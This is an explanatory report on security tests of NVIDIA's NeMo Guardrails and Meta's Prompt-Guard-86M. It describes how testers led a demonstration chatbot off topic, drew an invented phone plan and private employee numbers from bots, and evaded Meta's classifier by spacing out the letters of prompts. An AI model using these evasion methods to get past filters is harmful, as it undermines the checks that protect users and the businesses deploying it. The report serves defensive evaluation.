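# Robust Intelligence's findings on NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails (2023) and Meta Prompt Guard (2024)

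## Robust Intelligence and the market for LLM guardrails

Robust Intelligence was an AI security company that Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba started in 2019 and Cisco, the networking firm, bought in 2024. It twice published tests in which a free safety tool from a much larger company failed. In 2023 it tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for keeping chatbots within set limits. In Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), posted on 31 May, the testers describe getting a demonstration chatbot, meant only to discuss a US jobs report, to talk about the Franco-Prussian War and the plot of the *Back to the Future* films. The second part, posted on 9 June, reports that a fact-checking rule let through an invented phone plan and that a chatbot gave out private numbers from a mock staff database. In 2024 the company tested Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's small model for spotting attacks.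 According to Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), posted on 29 July, the model flagged all 450 harmful prompts in a test set, but only one after the testers changed the formatting of the text.

### Why companies put filters around language models

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text from a prompt, the text that a user or another program gives it. By early 2023 businesses were building LLMs into their own products. In *Right on Track*, NVIDIA's April 2023 announcement of NeMo Guardrails, Cohen mentioned uses such as customer service, summarising long documents and writing software.

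Most of those products have a narrow job, but an LLM can do much more than the job requires. A chatbot that a phone company wants for explaining its tariffs can also discuss the weather, take sides on an election or make up a tariff. Robust Intelligence called this breadth "both a blessing and a curse" and pointed out that many of the bad outputs on record were accidents, with no attacker involved. Press coverage also focused on accidents. AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations* (2023) describes the toolkit mainly as an answer to chatbots that make up facts ("hallucinations") and wander off the subject.

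Companies that develop LLMs train them to behave, typically by having people rate a large number of answers to prompts and adjusting the model to favour the kind that people rated well. But the model's customers can't easily change this behaviour afterwards, as Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) explain in *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's paper on the toolkit, and each new rule usually needs its own large set of ratings. The training can also fail. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes current models as still "highly vulnerable" to hostile prompts. A company that wants its own rules soon therefore adds a guardrail, which is software around the LLM that checks or steers its inputs and outputs.

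Some of the hostile prompts are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety training or its developer's instructions. The attacker is the person typing, who might, for instance, tell a shop's chatbot to disregard its instructions and print them.

Prompt injection is text from a user or third party that makes an application's model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It works because an LLM receives the developer's instructions and other people's text as one stream, with no firm boundary between them. *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Meta's tool, gives a mild example, a sentence asking the model to recommend one product over all others. If someone plants that sentence in a web page that a shopping assistant reads, it works against the shopper, who has typed nothing wrong.

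People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NVIDIA's paper, by Rebedea and colleagues, treats the two as the same, referring to "prompt injection (or jailbreak) attacks". In 2024, Robust Intelligence used the term "jailbreak" even more loosely, for a bypass of Meta's tool, which is a filter. The confusion matters in practice because a company that checks only what its users type does nothing to stop instructions planted in a web page.

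### Two ways to build a guardrail

One way is to give developers a toolkit for writing their own rules, as NVIDIA does with NeMo Guardrails. In NVIDIA's example, the developer lists a few sample greetings, such as "Hi" and "Hey there!", gives them a common name, and writes a short script in which the bot returns the greeting and asks how the user is. The software looks for the samples closest to each incoming message, so a greeting that nobody listed can still trigger the script. The developer can keep a bank's chatbot from discussing elections in the same way, by listing sample questions about politics and scripting a polite refusal. NVIDIA calls a single rule or check of this kind a rail.

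The other way is to train a small classifier, a model that assigns a label, such as "benign" or "malicious", to a piece of text. Email spam filters are a familiar example. Prompt-Guard-86M labels each input as benign, injection or jailbreak before it reaches the LLM. Depending on how the application is built, it might then block the message or hold it for a person to review. The model is small enough to run without the specialised chips that LLMs need, so a company can afford to use it before every call to the LLM. Meta suggests screening outside documents for both injections and jailbreaks, but users' messages only for jailbreaks, because application developers usually want to leave users some freedom in how they phrase things.

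This difference affects how the tools can be tested. A toolkit does nothing until someone writes rules for it and connects it to an LLM. Any test of NeMo Guardrails is therefore a test of particular rules running on a particular model, and when the bot misbehaves, the fault may lie with the rules, the toolkit or the LLM. Prompt-Guard-86M comes ready to use, though Meta recommends further training on a customer's own data. Everyone who downloads it gets the same model and can run it on a list of texts and count the labels. Meta's model card warns that attackers can also download it and test their prompts on a private copy for as long as they need.

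Evaluating a filter requires counting its mistakes on harmless text too, because a filter that flags everything catches every attack but is useless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. Even a low rate can mean many wrongly blocked messages, because harmless messages usually far outnumber attacks. When Rebedea and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails' moderation rails with one of OpenAI's models, the system blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. If a chatbot with the same rates received 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, it would block about ten attacks and about 200 harmless messages (2% of 9,990), so roughly 95% of the messages it blocked would be harmless. A test made up entirely of attacks, like the one Robust Intelligence ran on Meta's model, cannot measure the false positive rate.

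Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA advise against using NeMo Guardrails by itself, especially for safety, and Meta recommends adding other layers of protection to Prompt Guard. NIST similarly says that filters in general add some assurance, but that attackers can target the filter too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. NeMo Guardrails' moderation rails could fail this way because they use an LLM to judge whether a message or an answer is acceptable.

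### The company and its AI Firewall

Singer was a professor of computer science and applied mathematics at Harvard when he started the company. Harvard's *Prof. Yaron Singer* lists him on the faculty from 2013 to 2022, and on leave to build Robust Intelligence. His co-founder, Oshiba, had studied at Harvard and worked as a machine learning engineer. Their subject was robust machine learning, the study of models that keep working when their input data is odd, corrupt or hostile. In *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, Robust Intelligence complains that data science teams spend most of their time "firefighting" failures. Its remedy was the AI Firewall, software that learns a particular model's weaknesses and then wraps around it to protect it from mistakes.

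Calcalist's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021) describes Robust Intelligence's firewall as a product that monitors data and stops the data that leads to errors. Chatbots were not yet the company's focus. It raised $44 million in three rounds before ChatGPT was released. Sequoia Capital led the first two, of $3 million and $11 million, and co-led the third, of $30 million, with Tiger Global in December 2021.

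The company's chief technology officer was Hyrum Anderson. According to his Cisco biography, *Hyrum Anderson*, he had founded Microsoft's AI Red Team (a red team attacks systems to find their flaws). Anderson and Alie Fordyce, both by then at Cisco, wrote the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* with four others (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). His part in it is evidence of his expertise, but it also means that NIST's remarks on filters are not wholly independent of Robust Intelligence's.

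Robust Intelligence turned to LLMs as businesses adopted them. Its *New Capabilities to Stay Ahead of AI Risk*, published on 4 May 2023, advertised tests of generative models for false or toxic output and for security holes, along with a free database of risk scores for more than 170,000 public models. Less than four weeks later, the company published its first NeMo Guardrails findings. The market was becoming crowded. In September, Armilla AI (2023) announced "the first truly intelligent firewall" for generative AI, while Cisco now credits Robust Intelligence with "the industry's first AI Firewall".

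Cisco invested in Robust Intelligence a couple of years before buying it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Cisco announced the purchase on 26 August 2024 in *Fortifying the future of Security for AI* (2024). An update to that announcement says the purchase was completed on 24 September, though another Cisco page says October. On 15 January 2025, Cisco (2025) unveiled AI Defense, a product that tests AI models and screens their traffic, for release that March. Cisco calls Robust Intelligence "foundational" to it.

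### A competitor as tester

Robust Intelligence sold a guardrail, the AI Firewall, and also published reports of failures in other companies' guardrails. Both 2023 posts end with an invitation to request a demonstration of the AI Firewall. The July 2024 post originally ended without such an offer, but the version Cisco later put on its own site ends with one for AI Defense.

The advice in Robust Intelligence's 2023 posts also points readers towards its own products. The company advised readers to validate a model thoroughly before deployment, then tailor the guardrail to the weaknesses they find. Its sales page, *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, describes its two products working together in the same way and lists the NeMo Guardrails findings among the company's research achievements. The page also claims "the greatest performance of any guardrail offering" but gives no figures.

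Robust Intelligence's commercial interest doesn't make its findings false. Whether a chatbot told to stick to a jobs report talked about the Franco-Prussian War doesn't depend on who paid the tester. But a commercial interest can affect the choice of tool and settings, which conversations the testers publish, and how much weight the summary gives them. The 2023 tests need more care on these points, because the testers used NVIDIA's sample configurations, which NVIDIA had labelled as demonstrations, and showed selected chats without saying how many attempts had failed. They also wrote the detectors for the private-data test themselves. The 2024 test is easier to trust because it used one public model and a fixed list of prompts, and counted every result.

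Some of what Robust Intelligence wrote worked against its commercial interests. It called NeMo Guardrails "an impressive effort", reported that its limits on topic generally worked, and repeated NVIDIA's warning that the examples were not ready for real use. It also admitted that the detectors it had built itself might be poor. It told readers that guardrails and firewalls, including its own product, are no substitute for designing a system securely, which suggests that selling firewalls was not its only interest.

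Robust Intelligence did not report running its AI Firewall on the same prompts in either year, an omission that should matter to buyers. The posts are evidence that NVIDIA's examples and Meta's classifier failed, but not that the AI Firewall would have done better.

NVIDIA and Meta were not neutral either. NVIDIA gave the toolkit away and also sold it, with support, as part of its AI Enterprise software. The accuracy figures in the NeMo Guardrails paper and Meta's model card come from the companies that built the tools.

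## May and June 2023: the tests of NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA released version 0.1.0 of NeMo Guardrails on 25 April 2023. In the toolkit's *Changelog*, NVIDIA called it the "first alpha release", meaning an early version to try out. Cohen wrote in the launch announcement that the software included "all the code, examples and documentation businesses need" to make their chatbots safer. In its documentation, however, NVIDIA warned that the examples were there to show how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and strongly recommended strengthening them. Robust Intelligence published its first findings on this version five weeks after the release.

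### How the toolkit handles a message

NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the LLM and processes each message in three stages. Rebedea and colleagues gave the fullest account of these stages. They described a somewhat later version, but NVIDIA outlined the same basic steps at the launch.

In the first stage, the software works out what the user wants. The developer has grouped sample messages under short labels, which NVIDIA calls canonical forms. Questions about payrolls, for example, are labeled "ask about headline numbers". When a message arrives, a small model turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software picks the five samples whose numbers are closest. It puts those samples and their labels into a prompt, along with a description of the bot's job, an example conversation and the real conversation so far. The LLM then writes a label for the new message,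 which can be one the developer never listed.

The second stage determines the bot's next step. If the label matches one of the developer's scripts, the bot follows that script. Otherwise, the LLM chooses the next step, using similar scripts as a guide. For example, Rebedea and colleagues say that a travel bot with a script for booking bus tickets should be able to work out a similar one for flights.

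In the third stage, the LLM writes the reply using the chosen step and relevant passages from any documents the developer supplied. The developer can add checks that run before the reply is sent. For example, the fact-checking rail prompts an LLM for a yes-or-no answer on whether the passages support the draft reply. If the answer is no, a script can replace the reply with a message that the bot doesn't know.

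So the scripts are the only fixed rules in the process, and whether the right script runs depends on a label that an LLM writes. For *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) ran and reviewed NeMo Guardrails and two other open-source tools. They concluded that such tools supply only "the basic infrastructure", without research on whether and how developers can build a satisfactory guardrail from it.

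NVIDIA's own measurements indicate how often the process goes wrong. Rebedea and colleagues ran 231 banking customers' messages, covering 77 kinds of request, through the toolkit with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The system chose the right next step 83% of the time when it could draw on all the sample messages, 73% with three samples for each kind of request, and 63% with only one. The improvement with more samples supports NVIDIA's advice to strengthen the examples before using them. But even with all the samples, the system chose the wrong step about one time in six. A jobs-report bot has fewer kinds of request to tell apart, so its error rate could well be lower, at least while its users stay on the subject.

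### The jobs-report bot

Robust Intelligence first tested NVIDIA's jobs-report bot unmodified, running on text-davinci-003. The bot usually declined to discuss anything other than the jobs report, but the testers found it fairly easy to get it off topic, and this tended to start with subjects closely related to the report. Questions about health care worked well, presumably because the report covers jobs in that sector. Once the bot was off topic, the testers could move it further from the report, first to Quebec's health ministry, then to President George W. Bush and the Franco-Prussian War.

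The testers reported that they could get the bot to answer only factual questions, so Robust Intelligence overstated the result when it wrote in the post's summary that simple prompts eventually gave "unfettered access to the LLM". A bot that unexpectedly answers a history question does a business little harm in itself. The finding matters because developers would use the same kind of rail to keep bots off more sensitive subjects, such as politics.

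The way the toolkit labels messages may explain why some drift off topic led to more. The LLM writes each label with the conversation so far as context. Once that conversation includes an off-topic question and a helpful answer, the LLM has an example of the bot answering such questions, alongside the developer's samples. If it then gives the next question a label that matches no script, no fixed rule requires a refusal.

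The bot could also behave very differently after a restart. Robust Intelligence couldn't tell whether the guardrails, the LLM or both were responsible, and wanted an explanation before anyone relied on the toolkit. NVIDIA's *Changelog* suggests a partial explanation. An LLM with its temperature set to zero picks the most likely next word each time, and higher temperatures add chance. Version 0.2.0, dated 31 May, the same day as the first post, set the temperature to zero for labelling messages, choosing next steps and checking facts. Chance had therefore probably affected at least some of those decisions in version 0.1.0, so the same question could get an answer in one session and a refusal in another. This supports Robust Intelligence's view that the problems went beyond immature example rails, although this one was easy to fix. The wording of replies still varied because NVIDIA kept a higher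 temperature for writing them.

Some other oddities in the post are weaker evidence. The testers had repeatedly asked the bot to avoid a certain letter, and when they later asked it to avoid a certain word, it avoided both. They considered it unusual that the bot retained the earlier messages, but many users would expect a chatbot to keep following an instruction that nobody had withdrawn. On another occasion, the bot wrote a question to itself and then answered it. Text-davinci-003 continues whatever text it receives, and the toolkit gives it the conversation as a transcript, so it may have written the user's next line as well as its own.

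A more serious fault appeared at the end of one chat, when the bot answered a legitimate question about the jobs report, its only subject, with a stock "I don't know". The guardrail had let through questions about a film trilogy but turned this one away. Rebedea and colleagues show a fact-checking script for questions about an employment report that gives this kind of reply when the check fails, so a false alarm from that check is one possible cause.

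### Plan 55

In the second post, Robust Intelligence combined NVIDIA's examples with its own data. The testers invented a phone company with 50 plans and built a bot to recommend them. When they supplied the plans as a table, none of the details in the bot's answer came from the table. They attributed this to the LLM, because models at the time were poor at reading tables. They then rewrote the plans as sentences.

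Robust Intelligence then adapted NVIDIA's fact-checking rail to the phone plans. The bot answered the first three questions nearly perfectly, though in one answer it claimed to offer 30 GB of data a month and then recommended a plan that contradicted this. In its fourth answer it recommended "plan 55", with 30 GB a month for 69.99. The company had no plan 55, no plan with that much data and no plan that expensive. The rail passed the answer.

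NVIDIA told the testers that the LLM had difficulty verifying many facts in a single query. That fits the rail's design, in which one yes-or-no question has to cover everything in the reply and the supporting passages. In NVIDIA's own evaluation, Rebedea and colleagues gave the rail a set of answers, half of them true to a source text and half subtly false, and it judged 80% correctly. Text-davinci-003 was better at approving the true answers than at catching the false ones, so a miss like plan 55 is unsurprising. Four answers in one conversation are too few to give a failure rate. NVIDIA's figure is a better guide to the check's reliability, though it comes from different material.

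This test is the most relevant of the three to an ordinary business because nobody was attacking the bot. A customer who needs 30 GB a month would ask for it. The test also shows the danger of using an LLM for a check that doesn't need one. A few lines of code could have compared the plan's number and price with the company's list, and the toolkit lets developers add such code.

### Private data and the trust boundary

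In the third test, Robust Intelligence gave a bot a made-up table of employees, with one column standing in for US social security numbers, and tried to stop the bot from revealing those numbers. NeMo Guardrails came with no detector for private data, so the testers, who were new to the product, wrote three of their own and warned that these might be imperfect.

They also gave the column an unfamiliar name, in case the LLM had built-in defences against giving out social security numbers. This made sense for testing the detectors alone, but it may have removed a protection that a real system would have.

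The simplest detector searched the bot's reply for the column's name. It worked on plain questions but missed a reply that gave an employee's full number under a slightly different name. The fact-checking rail approved that reply because the number was correct. The testers then added a search for nine-digit numbers in the usual format. The bot gave a number in a format the search didn't match, with some digits wrong and others taken from a different employee's record. Finally, the testers had an LLM judge whether each reply contained anything from the private column, using a question modelled on NVIDIA's fact-checking rail. The LLM missed a reply that gave the correct last four digits of an employee's number. The testers conceded that they might have worded the question badly.

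The keyword and the number pattern failed for the same reason. Each detects only a particular form of words or digits, but an LLM can express the same content in many other forms, and usually will if the user asks. The user can therefore get past the detector with any form the developer didn't foresee. An LLM judge could in principle recognise the content in any form, but it can make mistakes, as it did here. Checking replies one at a time also lets an attacker collect a number over several replies, in pieces that don't look private by themselves.

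Robust Intelligence expected the problem to get worse as LLMs improve. The bot in its test made more mistakes as the questions became more complicated, and a better model would carry out an attacker's instructions more accurately. But a better model should also be better at judging what a reply reveals, and the test had no measurements that could show which effect is larger.

The company's main conclusion doesn't depend on that prediction. A trust boundary is the line in a system beyond which data or components are not trusted and access must be controlled by other means. If an LLM can read every employee's number and anyone can question the LLM, the numbers are already on the untrusted side, and a filter on the replies can only reduce the damage. Robust Intelligence advised developers to remove the private data from the bot's documents or disconnect the bot from them. It called using guardrails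 in such a system "a poor use of the technology".

NVIDIA gave much the same advice in its *Security Guidelines*, which tell developers to think of the LLM as a web browser "under the complete control of the user" and to treat everything it writes as untrusted. Before connecting a database to an LLM, developers should ask whether they would put it directly on the internet. The connecting software, not the LLM, should check what each user has permission to see. With this check, an employee could get her own number from the bot but not a colleague's, however she worded the request. NVIDIA also recommends screening for private information in addition to these controls. The toolkit now includes private-data detectors, but NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* still leaves access control to the application.

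Robust Intelligence acknowledged that the toolkit's developers discouraged the design it was testing. The test is best read as a demonstration of why that design is bad. It is weak evidence about NVIDIA's product, because the detectors that failed weren't NVIDIA's.

### The Financial Times report and NVIDIA's reply

The Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) brought the tests to a wider public but dropped that distinction. It reported that a small spelling change made "Nvidia's system" release personal information from a database, without mentioning that the records were fake or that Robust Intelligence had written the detectors. It also described the product as the NeMo Framework, the larger set of software for training and adapting language models to which NVIDIA was adding the guardrails. A law firm's retelling, Technology Law's *AI Software Manipulated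 into Leaking Sensitive Data*, attributed the leak to the "NVIDIA AI Platform".

The Financial Times had a stronger case with the jobs-report bot, since both the bot and its rails were NVIDIA's. It left out plan 55, where a check based on NVIDIA's own fact-checking rail had failed on an ordinary question. That failure was better evidence against the toolkit than the leak in the newspaper's headline.

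The newspaper reported that Robust Intelligence's analysts needed only hours to get past the restrictions. That gives some idea of the effort involved but not of how often the restrictions failed, and the posts gave only examples. Measuring a failure rate would require asking the bot a fixed list of questions, both on and off the subject, in many fresh sessions. NVIDIA added a tool for evaluating rails in version 0.3.0, at the end of June.

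The Financial Times also reported that Robust Intelligence had advised its clients to avoid NVIDIA's software. The company had written in both posts that the toolkit was "moving in the right direction", but this is compatible with the reported advice, since the second post also advised companies not to rely on the toolkit for live products. Still, "avoid" is blunter than the advice in the posts, and Robust Intelligence had a competing product. The more important advice was to keep private records out of the chatbot's reach, and a client who only switched to another guardrail would have missed it.

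NVIDIA didn't dispute the findings. The Financial Times reported that after it asked for comment, NVIDIA told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes. Robust Intelligence wrote that NVIDIA had welcomed its feedback, resolved one issue and planned to deal with the others in future releases. Neither account identifies the issue. At least two changes in version 0.2.0 could be the one NVIDIA meant, the temperature change and a bug fix for scripts that run over several messages, but the *Changelog* doesn't connect either with Robust Intelligence's report.

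Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots that keep to a developer's guidelines. He said Robust Intelligence's work had identified further steps that a developer would need to take before putting such a chatbot into production. He added that NVIDIA had received no other reports of the product misbehaving, but declined to say how many businesses were using it. Without that number, the lack of other reports means little. The toolkit had also been out for only about six weeks, and a company whose test chatbot went off topic had no particular reason to tell NVIDIA.

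The two companies disagreed about what the examples represented. NVIDIA saw them as demonstrations for developers to improve. Robust Intelligence thought they were "a great representation of how well their system can perform", though it accepted that more work would make the rails more effective. NVIDIA's banking results suggest that Robust Intelligence was wrong to treat the examples as typical, because changing only the number of samples changed the system's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The results also suggest that customisation wouldn't have removed the errors.

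### Three requirements for a guardrail

Both posts end with a list of what a guardrail should be able to do. The first item is "deterministic correctness", which means that the guardrail should give the right verdict on a prompt every time. The jobs-report bot failed this when its behaviour changed between sessions. Setting the temperature to zero helps with consistency but not with correctness, since a filter can make the same mistake every time.

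Robust Intelligence also wanted a guardrail to notice when a user spreads an attempt to get past it over several messages or gradually changes the subject, as the testers had done to reach the Franco-Prussian War. A developer can't solve this by making the chatbot forget earlier messages, because it needs them to understand a follow-up such as "and the month before?" The guardrail has to use those messages to judge what the user is doing, without allowing a new lapse because the bot has already made one.

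The last requirement, "intent idempotency", is that the verdict should stay the same when someone rewords a prompt or when the bot gives the same information in another form. (In mathematics, an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. "Invariance" would be closer to what the company meant.) The staff-records bot failed this requirement, which is probably the hardest of the three to meet because the same thing can be said in an unlimited number of ways. It is also easy to test, by taking prompts that a filter catches, changing their form but not their meaning, and counting how many the filter still catches.

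## July 2024: the test of Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M

Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1, its free LLM. Robust Intelligence published its test of the classifier six days later. It checked whether the classifier gave the same result when the form of an input changed, as Robust Intelligence had demanded of guardrails in 2023.

### How the classifier works

Meta built the classifier by fine-tuning mDeBERTa-v3-base, a small multilingual model from Microsoft. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. Meta describes the data as a mix of harmless web text, prompts and instructions for LLMs, and known injections and jailbreaks. Meta also added injections it had generated and data from its own attacks on earlier versions.

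The classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding, and all its later calculations start from these numbers. The embeddings take up 192 million of the model's roughly 279 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other 86 million, which are the "86M" in the model's name, combine a text's embeddings and produce a label. The model can read up to 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and check every piece.

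Prompt-Guard-86M labels text as "jailbreak", "injection" or "benign". "Jailbreak" is for explicit jailbreak attempts, "injection" is for text that seems to contain out-of-place commands or instructions directed at an LLM, and "benign" is for everything else. If an injected instruction also uses a jailbreaking technique, the model should label it a jailbreak.

The classifier has no information about where a text came from. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's study of the security risks of Llama 3, describes it as flagging inputs that look risky "in isolation". Meta therefore advises using both attack labels on third-party text but only "jailbreak" on users' messages, which normally are instructions to an LLM. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on Llama 3, the injections that the classifier should detect are instructions in third-party data.

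### Meta's scores and its warning

Meta published results for five sets of test data:

| Test data | Attacks caught (recall) | Harmless texts flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same datasets as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections from the same datasets as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from a separate English dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| The separate jailbreaks, machine-translated to cover eight languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
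| Injections hidden in documents | 71.4% | 1.0% |

The first two rows show the model at its best because the test examples resembled its training data. The last row matters most for security because *CYBERSECEVAL 3* calls injections in third-party text the largest realistic security risk for LLM applications, and the classifier missed more than a quarter of them. Meta's descriptions of the test data mention translation but not formatting changes, so a customer couldn't tell from the scores how the model would handle oddly formatted text.

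Later tests found much lower detection rates. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested the model on attacks against applications such as text summarisers. At its default setting, it caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. With a stricter threshold that lowered the false positive rate to about 1%, it caught 12.8%. They contrasted this with Meta's 71.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta counted either attack label as a catch and they counted only "jailbreak". They were also presenting their own detector. But Meta also reported a low figure for the original model in the model card for its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, where it catches 21.2% of the jailbreaks in a private test set at a false positive rate of 1%.

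Meta warned customers in 2024 that the classifier was "not immune to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they face. It gave two reasons for using the classifier anyway: less motivated attackers tend to use common techniques, which it detects easily, and an attack has to get past both the classifier and the LLM behind it. The first reason holds only if evasion is hard enough to deter such attackers.

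### Comparing the embeddings

Aman Priyanshu, an AI security researcher at Robust Intelligence, found the weakness by looking at what fine-tuning had changed. Microsoft's base model and Meta's classifier are both public, so he could take each token that they shared and compare its embedding in one with its embedding in the other. He measured the difference by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the change, ignoring whether a number went up or down. For a token whose embedding has n numbers, a₁ to aₙ before fine-tuning and b₁ to bₙ after it:

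MAE = (|b₁ − a₁| + |b₂ − a₂| + … + |bₙ − aₙ|) / n

Suppose a token's embedding has only three numbers, and fine-tuning changes them from (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) to (0.53, −0.20, 0.04). The changes are 0.03, 0 and 0.06, so the MAE is 0.09 / 3 = 0.03. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and Robust Intelligence reported a much smaller average MAE, below 0.0003, across all the shared tokens.

Priyanshu was interested in which tokens had changed most and least. Words connected with security had changed a good deal, as had "poem", which is used in a known attack that makes ChatGPT reproduce its training data, and more ordinary words such as "passage" and "news". Emojis, special characters and single letters of the English alphabet had barely changed. Priyanshu suspected a gap in the training and found that the classifier labeled text broken into separate letters as benign.

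The comparison led him to the weakness, but it doesn't prove the cause. During fine-tuning, a token's embedding changes mainly when the token appears in the training text. The letters' embeddings barely changed, which suggests that Meta's data contained few words broken into letters. That would explain why the model never learned to recognise attacks written this way. Outsiders can't check this because Meta hasn't released the training data, as *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) points out. Fine-tuning also adjusted the 86 million parameters that combine the tokens, and these could in principle have learned to recognise a broken-up word even though the embeddings of its letters had barely changed.

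Li and Liu's results fit a related explanation, that the filter relies on certain words and will miss an attack that breaks those words up. With the help of an LLM, they wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Prompt Guard and three other open filters each judged fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%. Li and Liu concluded that the filters had learned to use certain words as a shortcut to the verdict. Someone could settle the question by fine-tuning the base model twice, with and without broken-up text in the training data, and comparing the results.

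### The 450 prompts

Robust Intelligence then measured the effect on 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test set. The number of flagged prompts fell from 450 to one, a drop in accuracy from 100% to 0.2%, according to the post.

Priyanshu argued that the result was worse than the usual successful attack on a classifier. Researchers have long known how to change a classifier's output, but many of their methods need careful work on each input. Here one mechanical change worked on almost every prompt and required no knowledge of the model. This undermines Meta's argument about less motivated attackers, who could copy the change as easily as any other common technique. Robust Intelligence also called the method "easily transferable". The test supports this for different prompts, but the post has no results for other companies' filters.

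The figure of 100% is more doubtful than the fall. The set comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether LLMs refuse unsafe requests. The June 2024 version has ten requests for each of 45 topics, ranging from fraud and self-harm to legal advice, which most LLMs give when asked. Xie and colleagues phrased the basic requests as direct instructions and kept persuasion, ciphers and other disguises for separate versions. So the basic requests are harmful or at least questionable, but they generally don't try to override anyone's instructions, and Meta's "jailbreak" label is for prompts that do. Meta offered a different model, Llama Guard, for detecting harmful requests.

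Robust Intelligence nevertheless called the 450 requests "prompt injections" and counted either attack label as correct. According to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, the requests consisted of 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. These are almost certainly the classifier's own labels, because SORRY-Bench sorts its requests by topic and has no such categories, and the post says that the model identified all 450 prompts "as either injections or jailbreaks". SC Media also mentions a harmful question that the classifier labelled an injection although it contained no trick.

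If so, the result depends heavily on which of Meta's two recommended settings a customer used. SC Media reports that the one prompt the classifier still caught was an injection, which gives these figures:

| Labels that count as an attack | Flagged in original form | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Injection and jailbreak (advised for third-party text) | 450 (100%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Jailbreak only (advised for users' messages) | 17 (3.8%) | 0 |

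SORRY-Bench consists of requests that a user might type, so the second row is the relevant one for most chatbots. A company that followed Meta's advice would have let through 96% of these requests with their formatting unchanged, so changing the formatting reduced its protection far less than one would infer from the fall from 100% to 0.2%. The classifier isn't necessarily at fault for the 96%, since most of the requests weren't jailbreaks.

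### A label for almost anything

The classifier also applied the "injection" label to harmless text. When Jacob and colleagues tried the model by hand, it labelled "hello!" an injection. Meta's developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what they meant by prompt injection, so they ignored the "injection" label in their tests. In *Model classifies everything as unsafe*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reported that the model gave a sentence calling Mark Zuckerberg very clever an injection score of 0.99996 out of 1. Meta had suggested that customers who got too many false positives could raise the score required to treat a text as an attack, but this hardly helps when harmless sentences score so close to the maximum.

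Meta eventually dropped the label, explaining in the card for the classifier's successor that it had found the aim of detecting such instructions "too broad to be useful".

The test included no harmless prompts, so the score of 100% is weak evidence that the classifier could recognise harmful requests. The score after the formatting change is better evidence, because the classifier labelled 449 of the 450 requests benign after flagging all of them in their original form. This is a serious defect whatever the labels were supposed to mean.

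The 17 prompts that the classifier had labelled jailbreaks are the most relevant to Meta's advice on users' messages. The change worked on all of them, but 17 is a small sample. If the classifier still detected 16% of such prompts after the change, it would miss all of a random 17 about one time in twenty. A stronger test would have used several hundred real jailbreaks and injections, along with harmless texts in both formats, and reported the results for each label separately.

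### Getting past the filter is only the first step

An attacker who gets past the filter can do damage only if the LLM behind it understands the altered text and complies with it, and the application gives the LLM access to something worth attacking.

Robust Intelligence reported that LLMs do understand such text, and concluded that companies should take the method seriously. In its examples, according to SC Media, ChatGPT and Claude understood an altered request for their hidden instructions but refused it. A chatbot that used either of them behind Meta's filter would have withstood that attack, which fits Meta's point that an attack has to get past the LLM as well. But two refusals don't show how often an LLM would refuse such requests, and a company that installs a filter presumably doesn't want to depend on the LLM alone.

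Some evidence suggests that the same formatting can weaken an LLM's own defences. *All You Need Is S P A C E* (Dutta, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) reports that a similar change raised the share of violently offensive responses from Llama 3 from 55.8% to 66.0% in a test designed to provoke them. This effect is moderate, and far smaller than the effect on the classifier.

### Disclosure and press coverage

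Robust Intelligence privately told Meta about the weakness and suggested countermeasures. It also opened a public issue in Meta's Llama repository on GitHub. SC Media says the issue was opened the week before the post, so it appeared within five days of the model's release. The post followed on Monday 29 July and included a short program that makes the change automatically. Robust Intelligence wrote that Meta had by then acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. In a later version of the post, Cisco says that Meta fixed it.

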